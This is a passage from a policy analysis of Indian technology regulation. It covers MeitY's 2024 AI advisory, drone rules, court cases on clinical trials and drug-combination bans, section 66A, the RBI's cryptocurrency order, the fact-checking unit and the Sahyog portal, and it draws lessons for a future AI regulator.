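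The legal basis was weak too. MeitY presented the advisory as an application of the due diligence duties in the 2021 rules, but those rules did not require anyone to seek permission before offering a model. The rules also apply to intermediaries, and a company whose model writes its own answers may not be one. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024) quotes a lawyer who said the act's existing definitions were "being stretched too thin". IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* states that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law.

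Ignoring the letter was still risky, because a company could lose its safe harbour if a court later accepted the ministry's reading of due diligence. A large platform with other business before the government would probably have obeyed even if its lawyers doubted the legal argument.

Startup founders objected. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW. On 4 March the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on X that only large platforms needed permission and that startups did not. The advisory contained no such exemption. The minister had used a social media post to change who had to comply, and he could have reversed the change just as easily.

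On 15 March MeitY replaced the letter. Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* reports that the new version dropped both the permission requirement and the status report, but still required immediate compliance. The requirements for labels and warnings remained. *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, a note by the law firm JSA, attributes the change to ambiguities in the first text.

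Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) treats the quick withdrawal as evidence of agility rather than failure. He has a point, because a bad statute could have lasted for years, while this demand lasted two weeks. But the ministry corrected itself after well-connected founders complained in public. A hospital or small software firm with the same problem would have been much less likely to be heard. A short consultation would have revealed the same objections before anyone had to comply.

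It is also unclear who wanted the advisory. An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that another agency had influenced it and that it was not MeitY's own idea. The official is anonymous, and MeitY had an obvious interest in blaming someone else after the criticism. Still, the uncertainty is a drawback of governing by advisory. No minister has to defend an advisory in Parliament, as one must defend a bill, so the agency behind it may never have to explain itself.

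The replacement letter has some of the same faults as the first. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) judges the replacement's scope and legal force less clear than those of legislation or formal rules, and notes that it binds intermediaries and platforms rather than all AI developers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the March 2024 advisories in a table of India's AI instruments. The same table lists no AI regulator and no AI-specific powers. MeitY got almost immediate action with the first letter, but within two weeks it had lost some of the credibility it would need for later ones.

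### Drones: from a near-ban to simpler rules

India's drone rules also began with a sudden reaction, which Sivasubramanian and Chakravarty describe in *Regulating Emerging Technologies in India*, but the outcome was much better. In 2014 a Mumbai restaurant delivered a pizza by drone, and officials realised that they had no rules for such flights. That October the aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, banned civilian drones until it had written some, citing collisions and threats to security.

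The state imposed the ban with one public notice but took four years to replace it with rules. The regulator published draft guidelines in April 2016, collected comments for 21 days and then took no further action until it issued a second draft in November 2017. The final rules came out in August 2018 and took effect that December. The state's discretion let it prohibit drones quickly, and no deadline forced it to decide how to permit them.

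The 2018 drone system ran on the principle of "no permission, no take-off". Operators had to apply through an online platform called Digital Sky and also get written permission from the local police. In March 2021 the government made the system more complicated by issuing rules that required importers, manufacturers, traders, owners and operators to get official authorisation, and that set out detailed fines.

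In August 2021, five months later, the civil aviation ministry replaced those rules with a much simpler set. By the ministry's count, the number of forms fell from 25 to five, and the types of fee from 72 to four.

| | October 2014 | December 2018 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to fly | Civilian use banned pending rules | Needed before take-off | Not needed below 400 feet in "green" zones on an official map |
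| Main approvals | Several agencies, including defence and home affairs | Identification number, operator permit and written police permission | Registration for most drones; operator permit abolished |
| Compliance | Stay grounded | Fly by day, within sight and below 400 feet | Check the map and follow rules based on weight and use |
| Penalties | General aviation law | Prosecution, with prison possible | Fines under the drone rules of up to ₹100,000 |

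The August rules also abolished separate certificates for manufacture and maintenance, and let people fly small non-commercial drones without a pilot's licence. But most drone models still needed a type certificate, and operators still needed permission to fly near airports and other sensitive sites.

The 2018 drone rules show that a detailed law can leave officials wide discretion. They specified heights, weights and distances, but a police officer could still refuse permission for a flight that met all these limits. Each extra approval also gave another official a chance to delay an application or ask for a bribe. Sivasubramanian and Chakravarty blame rule-based, "command and control" regulation for burdening firms in this way. Their criticism applies much more to permission systems than to the kind of rule Schäfer recommends, which tells people in advance what they may do.

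The 2018 rules were detailed but vague about privacy. They made operators responsible for ensuring that "privacy norms of any entity are not compromised" without explaining what those norms were, so they gave little guidance to a householder who found a drone's camera hovering outside the window.

The old, burdensome system had favoured the state's own drones. In 2020, during the pandemic, the government opened a portal called GARUD to speed up exemptions for public bodies, while private operators waited for ordinary permission. Foreign-owned companies also faced restrictions until the new rules removed the limits on foreign ownership in August 2021. In February 2022, however, the government banned most imports of finished drones, which gave Indian manufacturers back some of the protection they had lost when the aviation rules changed.

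Under the new rules, someone with a light drone could check its weight and the map and know before a flight whether it was legal. The state gave up the chance to examine each flight in advance, but officials had fewer applications to process and could spend the time on dangerous flights. They could still close an area temporarily. The ministry's figures for forms and fees measure paperwork and do not show that operators obey the new rules or that the skies are safer.

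The reform was possible partly because weight, height and location are easy to measure and are good indicators of how dangerous a flight is. A regulator cannot sort general-purpose AI models by risk as simply, but it can sort their uses. It could require registration for the riskier uses without making every deployer wait for permission.

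## Court intervention in drug regulation

Since 2012, Indian judges have twice intervened heavily in drug regulation. Health campaigners asked the Supreme Court to make CDSCO stricter about clinical trials, and drug companies asked the Delhi High Court to stop the health ministry from banning hundreds of their products. Both groups exploited officials' failure to record good reasons for large numbers of decisions.

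### The clinical trials petition

India opened up to global clinical trials, which test a drug in several countries at once, in 2005. Sariola, Jeffery and colleagues write in *How Civil Society Organisations Changed the Regulation of Clinical Trials in India* (2018) that companies came for low salaries, English-speaking staff and a large pool of patients. One doctor they interviewed thought consent meant little when a trial was the only way a patient could get treatment.

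CDSCO approved almost all applications to run clinical trials. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Clinical Trials* (2012), a reply to Parliament, lists 488 permissions for 492 applications in 2009. From 2009 until late 2012, CDSCO granted 1,544 permissions and made 14 routine inspections of trial sites and companies, about one for every 110 permissions. It also looked into nine cases of alleged irregularities.

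In 2012 Swasthya Adhikar Manch (Health Rights Forum), a campaign group from Indore in Madhya Pradesh, filed a public interest petition in the Supreme Court. It had documented local trials that enrolled people without proper consent and did not adequately compensate injured participants or the families of those who died. According to *Regulatory developments in the conduct of clinical trials in India* (Roy Chaudhury and Mehta, 2016), the group wanted an investigation of about 400 trials from the previous five years.

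### What the court ordered in 2013

On 3 January 2013 the court put trials of new chemical entities (new drug substances) under the direct supervision of the health secretary, the health ministry's most senior civil servant. According to CDSCO, the ministry set up two committees in February to carry this out. A global trial now had to satisfy a panel of specialists, then a Technical Committee, and finally an Apex Committee chaired by the health secretary.

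New compensation rules followed on 30 January. According to *Ethics Standards (HRPP) and Public Partnership (PARTAKE) to Address Clinical Research Concerns*, they required a sponsor, the company or body behind a trial, to pay even if the experimental drug failed to work. Because trials are run to find out whether a drug works, this made ordinary research expensive. Later amendments limited such payments to patients who had not received the standard care promised in the trial plan. The court probably sped up the compensation rules but was not their only cause, since the ministry had already published drafts by November 2012, after the parliamentary committee's report on CDSCO.

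The Supreme Court of India issued its next major order in *Swasthya Adhikar Manch And Ors v. Union Of India* (2013) on 21 October. CDSCO had approved 162 global trials since 2011, but 157 of the approvals predated the January order and had not gone through the two new committees. The government agreed to send all 157 back for review. The judges told the committees to consider whether the benefits to patients outweighed the risks, whether the drug improved on existing treatments, and whether India had an unmet need for it. LiveLaw's *157 clinical trials blocked by Supreme Court* treated the order as a halt, but the order only postponed the court's decision on those trials.

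The other five trials could start once a system was in place to video-record patients' consent. CDSCO went much further and required recordings in all clinical trials from 30 November, although a government expert committee under Roy Chaudhury had recommended them mainly for vulnerable patients. Companies protested, and in July 2015 the government cut the requirement back to vulnerable patients in trials of new substances. CDSCO also capped the number of trials a doctor could run at once and set a minimum number of hospital beds, but later dropped both rules. A regulator under court supervision has good reason to overreact, because judges can see when a trial goes wrong but don't see the trials that strict rules prevent.

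### Trial numbers before and after

The ministry's replies to Parliament, including one from the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare (2015), give these totals:

| Year | Applications | Permissions | Permissions as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 492 | 488 | 99% |
| 2010 | 546 | 529 | 97% |
| 2011 | 306 | 283 | 92% |
| 2012 | 480 | 253 | 53% |
| 2013 | 207 | 73 | 35% |
| 2014 | 230 | 198 | 86% |

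Permissions fell by 456 between 2010 and 2013. The court cannot have caused most of this decline, because more than half of it (246) came in 2011, before the campaigners had filed their petition. Sariola and colleagues attribute the early fall mainly to attention from activists and the press, and partly to the recession.

The number of applications shows how willing companies were to run trials in India, while the share that CDSCO granted depends more on the regulator. This distinction is rough because some permissions were for applications from earlier years. In 2012 applications rose by more than half but permissions fell, which suggests that the regulator was holding up trials. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta report that some of its advisory committees had not met for over a year. In 2013 companies and the regulator both pulled back, and only five global trials passed the new screening in the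 first eight months of the year. Permissions recovered quickly in 2014 but applications barely did, so companies stayed wary even after the committees had started approving trials again.

Permissions ranged from 129 to 216 a year between 2015 and 2018, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Clinical Trials of Medicines* (2016) and *Clinical Trials* (2019). The total was lowest in 2016, after the government had relaxed the strictest measures, so the totals also changed for reasons unrelated to the court. *Over 9,000 Serious Adverse Events Reported in India Clinical Trials* (Roy, 2026) gives 284 permissions for 2025, a little over half the 2010 figure.

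### Protection or lost research?

Sariola and colleagues see the reforms as a success for patients' rights. They belonged to some of the networks they describe, which gave them unusual access but a stake in the result. *Across Time*, a history of Indian trials, describes an "over-correction" in which sponsors held back until the new requirements became clearer. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta think some of the measures were over-zealous but praise CDSCO for revising them, though Roy Chaudhury had proposed some of the reforms he was judging.

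Some research left India. Sariola and colleagues report that AstraZeneca and the American research contractor Quintiles closed units in Hyderabad and Bangalore. In 2018 the World Health Organization also warned that draft compensation rules might send sponsors elsewhere, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Clinical Trials* (2018). The draft would have required a sponsor that disputed a claim to pay 60% in advance, with no refund if it won.

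Data on deaths in clinical trials offer some support for the view that the reforms protected patients. Many participants who die during trials die of the disease they already had, so officials must decide which deaths the trial caused. They attributed 16 of the 436 deaths reported for 2012 to the trials, or 3.7%. For 2013, they attributed 46 of the 534 deaths they had examined, or 8.6%, according to the Press Information Bureau (2015). The most likely explanation is that officials examined deaths more closely under the new rules and identified some that they would previously have attributed to illness, although a few unusually dangerous trials could also have raised the share.

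A family gets compensation for a death in a clinical trial only if officials attribute the death to the trial. Sponsors had already paid for 21 of the 22 deaths that officials attributed to trials in 2010, and for all of those in 2011. The old system's main fault was therefore probably how officials decided which deaths trials had caused. For deaths between 2015 and 2017, sponsors had paid about ₹38 million by August 2018, or roughly ₹780,000 for each death that officials attributed to a trial.

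None of this establishes that trials became safer. The ministry's figures for those later years do not include the number of participants, so nobody can calculate a death rate from them. The permission totals show that the 2013 screening held up trials, but they count a valuable cancer trial and a pointless one equally. Measuring how much useful research India lost would require a review of the individual trials that companies delayed or abandoned.

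By 2026 the government was trying to attract clinical trials again. India has about 15% of the world's disease burden but only 4% of its trials, according to a consultants' report cited in Business Standard's *Clinical trials beyond metros* (2026). Much of the remaining delay comes from hospital contracts and preparation, which changes in court orders would not shorten.

### Drug combinations that states licensed without approval

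A fixed-dose combination puts two or more medicines into one product in a set ratio. Some are useful because patients take fewer pills, but others make little medical sense. One Indian product combined the painkillers nimesulide and diclofenac, which act on the same enzyme. Experts found that the pair might relieve pain no better than one drug alone, while adding together the risks to the stomach, kidneys and liver.

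New medicines have needed central approval since 1961, according to *Sales and regulatory status of fixed dose combination psychotropic drugs in India*, but state authorities licensed many combinations without it. McGettigan, Roderick and colleagues (2015) note in *Use of Fixed Dose Combination (FDC) Drugs in India* that the parliamentary committee thought unclear rules about the states' powers before May 2002 might have contributed. Those unclear rules would not excuse licences issued after that date.

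The union government first tried to take combination drugs off the market in 2007, when it told states to cancel the licences for 294 of them. Nobody knows why it chose those 294. The Madras High Court suspended the order. Experts later reviewed the list and found 42 duplicates and 44 products that were already illegal. They judged 83 of the others rational and 56 irrational, and wanted more evidence or further study for most of the rest. The Supreme Court accepted their report in December 2017. The delay saved the 83 rational medicines from a careless ban, but it also let companies keep selling the irrational ones.

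The government's next attempt was more systematic. From 2012 it gave companies 18 months to prove that their unapproved combinations were safe and effective, and received applications for 2,911 products. Ten expert committees examined only about 295 applications. In September 2014 the ministry gave the task to a new committee under C.K. Kokate, a pharmacy professor. The committee met for 11 days to consider about 6,320 applications, or roughly 575 per day of full meetings, with help from a smaller group that met twice.

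Kokate's committee judged 1,493 products rational and 344 irrational. It wanted further study of 944 and more data on 126. The ministry banned the 344 on 10 March 2016.

### Did the ministry have to consult its board?

Companies challenged the ban in hundreds of petitions, and the Delhi High Court quashed it in December 2016. The court held that the ministry should first have consulted the Drugs Technical Advisory Board, which the drugs act set up as a panel of officials, doctors, academics and an industry representative. High courts in Karnataka and Madras had already ruled that the ministry did not have to consult the board before banning a drug, so the legal position depended on where a company sued.

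The dispute was about section 26A of the act. It lets the union government regulate, restrict or prohibit a drug in the public interest if it is "satisfied" that at least one of these conditions applies:

- The drug is likely to involve a risk to people or animals.
- It lacks the therapeutic value claimed for it.
- It contains ingredients in quantities that have no therapeutic justification.

The companies argued that Parliament had set up the board to advise on technical matters, and that banning a medicine was plainly one. They said that if the ministry could choose when to ask for advice, it could act arbitrarily.

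The Supreme Court disagreed in *Union of India and Anr. v. Pfizer Limited and Ors* (2017). Section 26A does not mention the board, while several other sections do. The same 1982 amendment that added section 26A also wrote the board into two other sections, so the judges concluded that Parliament had left it out of section 26A on purpose. They gave the example of a combination that 50 countries had banned on expert advice, which they said India could ban on that evidence without asking its own board. Courts could still strike down a ban if the ministry had relied on irrelevant material or none.

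The ministry had won the legal argument, but its ban did not take effect. The judges could not tell why Kokate's committee had condemned each product, or why the ministry had not restricted some of them instead. They sent nearly all the cases to the board after all, as lawyers for the companies and the government had suggested. The board had six months to hear the companies and the All India Drug Action Network, a health campaign group. For each product, it had to identify which condition in section 26A applied and, if it wanted a ban, explain why a restriction would not be enough. The court separately cancelled the bans on 15 older products because the government had never meant Kokate's committee to review them.

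The board's sub-committee was in place by February 2018. The consultation took less than seven months, and the ministry banned 328 combinations on 7 September. The ministry did not have to consult the board in 2016, but doing so might have avoided much of the 30-month dispute.

### What stayed on the market

Companies could keep selling the disputed products for most of those 30 months. The Supreme Court's 2017 order expressly left existing arrangements in place until the ministry issued new bans. Another 1,070 products had never been on the banned list because Kokate's committee wanted further study or more data.

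Sales figures suggest that the 2018 ban worked on the products it named. *India's ban on antimicrobial fixed-dose combinations* used national private-sector data on medicines against infections and found that sales of the banned combinations fell, but sales of combinations that were still legal rose. Banning products by name left doctors and pharmacists with plenty of similar ones, though national totals cannot show whether the same patients switched from one to the other. In August 2024 the ministry banned 156 more combinations, including treatments for colds, fevers and infections (Favas KT, Sharma and Sah, 2024, *Navigating the Impact of India's Recent Ban on Fixed-Dose Combinations*).

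Litigation over some of the 2018 bans lasted until this year. Two of the bans covered versions of a three-drug diabetes pill with 850 mg or 1,000 mg of metformin. CDSCO had approved a 500 mg version. The sub-committee accepted that some patients needed all three drugs. It recommended banning the 1,000 mg version because of the risk of low blood sugar and the lack of safety data, and the 850 mg version partly because having so many strengths available could cause dosing errors. In February 2019 a single high court judge quashed both bans, finding the reasons inadequate. The government filed its appeals 280 days late.

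In January 2026, two Delhi High Court judges restored the bans in *All India Drug Action Network v. Lupin Ltd*. They held that a combination needs its own safety data even if each ingredient is approved separately, and called courts "institutionally ill-equipped" to settle questions of pharmacology. They were probably right on both points. But they also held that any failure by the sub-committee to follow the Supreme Court's directions was not enough to invalidate the bans. This weakens a useful safeguard, because a judge can tell without knowing pharmacology that an expert committee has not explained why a restriction would be inadequate.

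### What courts add and what they cannot supply

Courts can make officials reach decisions and explain them. Roy Chaudhury and Mehta report that CDSCO began publishing how each approved trial met the Supreme Court's three criteria. In the combinations case, the board's sub-committee heard both sides and, according to the government's lawyer, cited 395 scientific publications.

Judges do best when they ask for reasons and set a deadline. They did worse in 2013, when they added committees to a regulator that was already struggling to convene its existing ones. They also depended on that regulator for information, since the figures on the 162 approved trials came from a health ministry affidavit.

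A court has no inspectors or laboratories. It can order hospitals to record patients' consent, but someone has to watch the recordings and visit the hospitals. After a ban, state officials have to find the pills still on sale and test suspicious ones. CDSCO gained staff after 2013, and two organisations trained more than 800 ethics committee members, but the government had to provide the people and the money.

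Access to the courts is also uneven. Companies filed more than 500 petitions against the 2016 ban, and each had sales to protect while its case was pending. Few patients would sue over a useless drug combination. The Supreme Court partly corrected this imbalance by requiring the board to hear the campaign group.

An AI regulator should expect similar lawsuits if it bans a product, and could prepare by publishing its evidence and its reasons for rejecting milder measures when it announces the ban. If it won in court, it would still need to check whether hospitals and banks had stopped using the product. Banning AI products by name would work less well than it did for medicines, because a developer can release a slightly different model under a new name within days.

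## Court intervention in internet and cryptocurrency regulation

In the drug cases, judges mostly objected that officials had not recorded good reasons for their decisions. Challengers to internet and cryptocurrency rules argued that the rules themselves were too vague, too broad or beyond the government's powers. Between 2015 and 2024, Indian courts struck down a criminal offence, a central bank order and a government fact-checking unit. In 2025 a high court upheld Sahyog, the portal that officials use to send removal notices to platforms, and the appeal has stalled.

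### Section 66A and the 2015 ruling

Section 66A of the Information Technology Act made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to send online messages that were "grossly offensive", had a "menacing character" or caused "annoyance" or "inconvenience". Human Rights Watch (2016) reports that police mostly used it to arrest peaceful critics, including two students who had complained on social media about a political strike. Parliament had hardly examined the bill that added the section. The two houses passed it on consecutive days in December 2008, according to a timeline in *What we learned while developing the Zombie Tracker* (Anand, 2021).

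Shreya Singhal, a law student, petitioned the Supreme Court in November 2012. Two months later, the government issued an advisory that required a senior police officer to approve any arrest under Section 66A. The advisory did little to limit the section's use. Sekhri and Gupta (2018), in *Section 66A and other legal zombies*, put the number of arrests under it at around 2,000 in 2014.

India's Supreme Court struck down Section 66A of the Information Technology Act in March 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*. Its main objection was that the section was vague. The court noted that even trained judges could disagree about whether the same message was grossly offensive, so an ordinary user could not know in advance what was a crime. The government promised to apply the section reasonably, but the court refused to rely on this because the promise would not bind a later government.

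*Free Speech Under the Indian Information Technology Act* (Bhatia, 2015) explains that in the same judgment the court upheld section 69A, the power to block online material. Unlike section 66A, section 69A listed the permitted grounds, and its rules provided for a committee and a hearing. Officials also had to write down their reasons, which the judges thought would let people challenge an order in court. The secrecy of the blocking process has since weakened that safeguard.

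### How police kept using a void law

Police kept using section 66A for years after the ruling. Human Rights Watch describes one arrest made months later. Sekhri and Gupta report that in 2017 an 18-year-old named Zakir Ali Tyagi spent 42 days in jail over a Facebook comment. He had asked whether the Ganges, which a court had declared a living entity, would face criminal charges if someone drowned in it.

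Sekhri and Gupta searched two legal databases for cases after the ruling. One listed 45 for the first nine months of 2018, and the other listed 21 between the ruling and September 2018. These numbers are far below the true totals because the databases mainly index high court orders and miss most district courts and all police records. National crime statistics for 2015 and 2016 also showed widespread arrests, but the crime records bureau later attributed those figures to a data-processing error. It then stopped publishing figures for the section, which removed the easiest way to check whether police were obeying the court.

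A later count by the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, was much higher, at more than 1,500 cases filed after the ruling, according to Scroll's *No citizen will be prosecuted under scrapped Section 66A of IT Act* (2022). The foundation estimated that at least 1,000 people still faced proceedings. *No more prosecutions under Section 66A of IT Act* (2022), from the exam-preparation site IAS Score, gives 745 pending cases. That figure is compatible with the foundation's estimate because it covers only 11 states and one case can have several defendants.

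The ruling still made a large difference. The 1,500 cases over seven and a half years average about 200 a year, compared with some 2,000 arrests in the last full year before the judgment. The real fall was probably smaller than tenfold, because arrests and cases are not directly comparable and the later count is incomplete. Most of the illegal use seems to have stopped, but hundreds of people a year could still be charged with an offence that no longer existed.

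A void law can survive in this way partly because the words of a struck-down section stay in the statute until Parliament deletes them. In 2018 the government's official online collection of laws still carried section 66A, and commercial publishers reproduced it, so a constable who looked up the offence would have found it.

Sekhri and Gupta also found that India had no regular method for telling police stations and lower courts about Supreme Court decisions. They thought it more likely that many officials did not know about the decisions than that they were defying the court on purpose. *Section 66A returns to its grave after accidental resurrection* (Apar, 2019) recounts how a February 2019 Delhi High Court judgment about streaming services cited section 66A by mistake while summarising the IT ministry's argument.

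Ignorance only partly explains why police used section 66A. They nearly always added it to other charges, and its vague wording made it convenient. After newspapers reported Tyagi's case and another like it, the police replaced section 66A with section 66, which covers hacking and similar offences, although neither man had hacked anything.

Enforcement of the ruling depended on defendants. A defendant with a good lawyer could ask a high court to end the case, but if the lawyer did not mention the 2015 judgment, the court often didn't either. Sekhri and Gupta found that the same Kerala High Court judge had used the judgment to end some prosecutions and not mentioned it in other orders. The consequences can be worse than a few weeks in jail. In 2012 a Rajasthan court sentenced a man to death under a murder provision that the Supreme Court had struck down about 30 years earlier, and the high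 court caught the error only during its compulsory review of death sentences.

The authorities tried three times to pass the message down:

- In February 2019 the Supreme Court ordered that copies of the judgment go to courts, senior state officials and police chiefs. The People's Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL), a rights group, had asked it to act.
- In July 2021, after PUCL went back to court, the home ministry told states to stop police stations from registering new cases. Supreme Court Observer's *Implementation of S.66A IT Act* notes that Parliament had still not removed the section.
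- In October 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) told police chiefs and home secretaries to instruct their entire forces, deleted the charge from all pending cases, and required any publication that quotes the section to tell readers it is void.

Unlike the earlier attempts, the 2022 order dealt with the statute books as well as the officials. But it left out the penalties PUCL had requested, so an officer who ignored it risked very little. According to LiveLaw (2022), PUCL wanted disciplinary action against officers who registered such cases, and contempt proceedings against those who continued after learning that the section was void. Configuring police computer systems to reject the section number would probably have prevented more of these cases than sending another round of letters.

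### The central bank's cryptocurrency order

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, told the banks and other firms it regulates to stop serving anyone who dealt in virtual currencies such as bitcoin, including existing customers. The order did not make cryptocurrency illegal, but an exchange without a bank account cannot easily take its customers' rupees. *Let's Trade Crypto* (Dewan and Naik, 2020) describes the order as effectively a ban on trading.

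An industry association challenged it. In the Supreme Court of India's *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India* (2020), three judges first accepted that the RBI had the power to act, even before any harm occurred. They then asked whether it had used that power proportionately. The test has four steps:

1. Does the measure have a legitimate purpose?
2. Is it rationally connected to that purpose?
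3. Would a less restrictive measure work as well?
4. Is the benefit worth the damage to the right in question, here the right to carry on a trade?

The RBI's order passed the first two steps. Protecting the banking system is plainly a legitimate purpose, and cutting off the exchanges would reduce the banks' exposure to them. The order failed because it severely damaged a lawful business while the RBI could not show what harm it was preventing. The judges wanted evidence of "at least some semblance of any damage" to the firms the RBI regulated, but the RBI could offer none, although the exchanges had been using banks for years.

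The law firm note *Supreme Court Decision on Regulation of Virtual Currencies* (AZB & Partners, 2020) points out that the court struck down the order only because it was disproportionate. The government's indecision also weakened the RBI's case. Trading was legal, and official committees had produced two draft bills that took opposite positions on whether it should be.

The court accepted that the RBI could act before harm occurred, but then faulted it for not showing that any harm had occurred. Requiring such evidence is reasonable when damage builds up gradually and a regulator can watch for early signs, but it works badly for rare and severe accidents because the first evidence may be the accident itself.

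An AI regulator that barred every bank in the country from using a model would face the same objection. It could improve its chances in court by first collecting accident reports and test results. Some of these could come from abroad, since the Supreme Court accepted in 2017 that foreign evidence could support a drug ban. A narrower order would also help, such as one that stopped banks from using the model to reject loan applicants but let them use it to draft letters.

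### The fact-checking unit

In April 2023 MeitY amended its rules for intermediaries to provide for a government fact-checking unit, which would identify "fake, false or misleading" online content about the union government's business. A platform that kept hosting such content could lose safe harbour, its protection from liability for what users post. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024) predicted that the government would appoint all of the unit's members.

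Kunal Kamra, a political comedian, and media organisations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. The government promised not to set up the unit while the court considered the case. The Supreme Court of India (2024) later recorded that the government had extended this promise 11 times, and then until judgment.

The January 2024 judgment was split. Gautam Patel struck the rule down, and Neela Gokhale upheld it. She thought a power was not invalid merely because officials might abuse it. The case went to a third judge, A.S. Chandurkar, who declined to keep the unit on hold while he decided. The government set up the unit on 20 March. The Supreme Court suspended it the next day, as JURIST's *India Supreme Court halts government fact-checking unit amid free speech concerns* (2024) reports.

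In September 2024 Chandurkar sided with Patel, and the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024) gave formal effect to the majority view on 26 September, almost 18 months after the amendment. The rule did not define "fake, false or misleading", and Bar & Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* emphasises that the rule made the government the final judge of claims about itself. Sinha (2024), in *Sanity Prevails as Bombay High Court Strikes Down India Government's Fact Check*, welcomed the result for ending, "at least for now", more than a year of confusion.

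The split shows how hard it was for a platform to know its legal position. Two judges heard the same arguments about the same few words and reached opposite conclusions, much as the Supreme Court had warned when it struck down section 66A.

### Sahyog and X's challenge

Officials use the Sahyog portal to send platforms notices under section 79(3)(b), the safe harbour clause. Section 69A requires listed grounds and review by a committee, but these notices require neither. The official who sends a notice decides whether the material is unlawful. A platform that disagrees can leave the post up but risks liability for it.

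X, formerly Twitter, argued in the Karnataka High Court that officials were using section 79(3)(b) to avoid the safeguards in section 69A. It relied heavily on *Shreya Singhal*, which had upheld section 69A largely because of those safeguards. According to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*, the government replied that the portal merely coordinated action against unlawful content.

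Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the challenge on 24 September 2025 in a 351-page judgment. He held that *Shreya Singhal* had dealt with the 2011 rules and did not govern the 2021 rules. He also held that X could not invoke the constitutional right to free speech, because only citizens have it. Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey explain in *Due Diligence over Due Process?* that he treated the rule behind the notices as a valid due diligence duty that was neither vague nor arbitrary. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* accuses him of "paying lip service" to the constitution's limits on restricting speech.

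The Leaflet's criticism is persuasive because the 2015 court had upheld section 79(3)(b) only on a narrow reading, and a ministry's new rules cannot change what a section of an act means. The judge's point about citizenship is more conventional, and it matters for AI because most frontier developers are foreign. If it stands, these developers will need to rely on other rights or hope that Indian users and companies sue alongside them.

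X appealed. LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* reports that X received 29,118 government requests to remove content in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91%. X offered these figures to rebut the judge's finding that it meant to defy Indian law. They also suggest that a court can do little about individual removals. About 160 requests arrived each day, and no judge could examine more than a handful of them, so only a challenge to the removal power itself could affect them all.

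That challenge is now on hold. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports that the Supreme Court stayed four cases on 22 July 2026: X's appeal, an appeal by Digipub (an association of digital news publishers), and two newer petitions in Bombay, one of them from Kamra. The union government had asked the Supreme Court to take over all four and decide whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional. Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reports that the Bombay High Court adjourned its two cases indefinitely on 11 September.

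The stay stopped the hearings, but officials can still use the Sahyog portal. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports that a third high court, in Gujarat, has meanwhile directed X to connect to the portal in a public interest case about deepfakes, and that X asked the court on 14 August to change that direction. X therefore faced an order to join a system whose legality it could not, for now, contest in its own appeal.

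### Who bears the cost of delay

The four disputes differ more in what happened while the courts were deciding than in how long they lasted. The fact-checking rule had little practical effect because the government held off and the Supreme Court then intervened within a day. Section 66A stayed in force throughout its case, and police arrested thousands of people. The cryptocurrency order also stayed in force, for almost two years, so the exchanges had to do without banking services until they won. Suspending a doubtful rule early can protect people better than a good judgment several years later, but if courts suspended every challenged rule, companies would have a reason to challenge all of them.

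Differences between high courts add to the uncertainty. The Bombay High Court found one of MeitY's rules for intermediaries too vague, while the Karnataka High Court found that another was not. The rules are worded differently, so the rulings do not strictly contradict each other, but a company's lawyers would have struggled to predict both. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) counted 17 petitions against the 2021 rules still pending in Delhi more than four years after those rules came out. Moving related cases to the Supreme Court, as the government wants for Sahyog, would eventually produce a single answer, but it prevents anyone from getting an answer until then.

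The government could have avoided much of this litigation with better drafting.

| Measure | Time from start to first ruling | Fault that invited the challenge | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 66A | More than five years | Criminal penalties for "annoyance" and other undefined harms | An offence limited to specific acts, such as threats of violence |
| Cryptocurrency order | 23 months | A complete cut-off without evidence of harm to banks | Identity checks, with a cut-off for exchanges that failed them |
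| Fact-checking unit | Nine months, to a split decision | Undefined terms, and a government body judging claims about the government | Published corrections with no effect on safe harbour |
| Sahyog notices | About 11 months; appeal stayed | A takedown power drawn from a clause about platforms' immunity | A separate power with listed grounds, a hearing and an appeal |

MeitY's first AI advisory had two of these faults, an undefined key term and a power with no clear basis in the parent rules. If the ministry had not withdrawn it, a company could have challenged it with much the same arguments that succeeded against section 66A and the fact-checking unit.

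Defenders of the courts can fairly reply that nothing else had stopped these measures. Parliament passed section 66A in two days and left it in the statute for years after the court struck it down. The 2013 advisory did not curb arrests. The committees that review blocking orders consist of officials, and no outside body was going to oversee the fact-checkers. On this record, judicial review was slow and incomplete, but a weaker court would have left police free to arrest people for sending annoying messages. The delays are a reason to build more checks into the regulator, such as public consultation and written reasons, so that fewer disputes need a judge.

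A court victory is also of limited use if officials and companies never hear about it. Even well-staffed banks were still citing the RBI's cancelled order in warnings to customers more than a year after the cryptocurrency judgment, and the RBI had to tell them to stop in May 2021. An AI law could require the regulator to notify every registered deployer within a week when a court cancels or changes a rule, and to correct the official text at the same time. This would take little work if the regulator already kept a register of deployers, but would be nearly impossible without one.

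## What a state can control when AI models are built abroad

Indian authorities can enforce an order against a foreign company only if the company has staff, assets or customers in India that it does not want to lose. The big internet platforms have all three. A company that develops frontier models may have only customers there, many of whom may use its model through another company's product.

### From the developer to the user

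Suppose a company in California trains a model, and a hospital in Pune uses it through a paid cloud service to summarise patient records. The Indian state could try to intervene at eight points.

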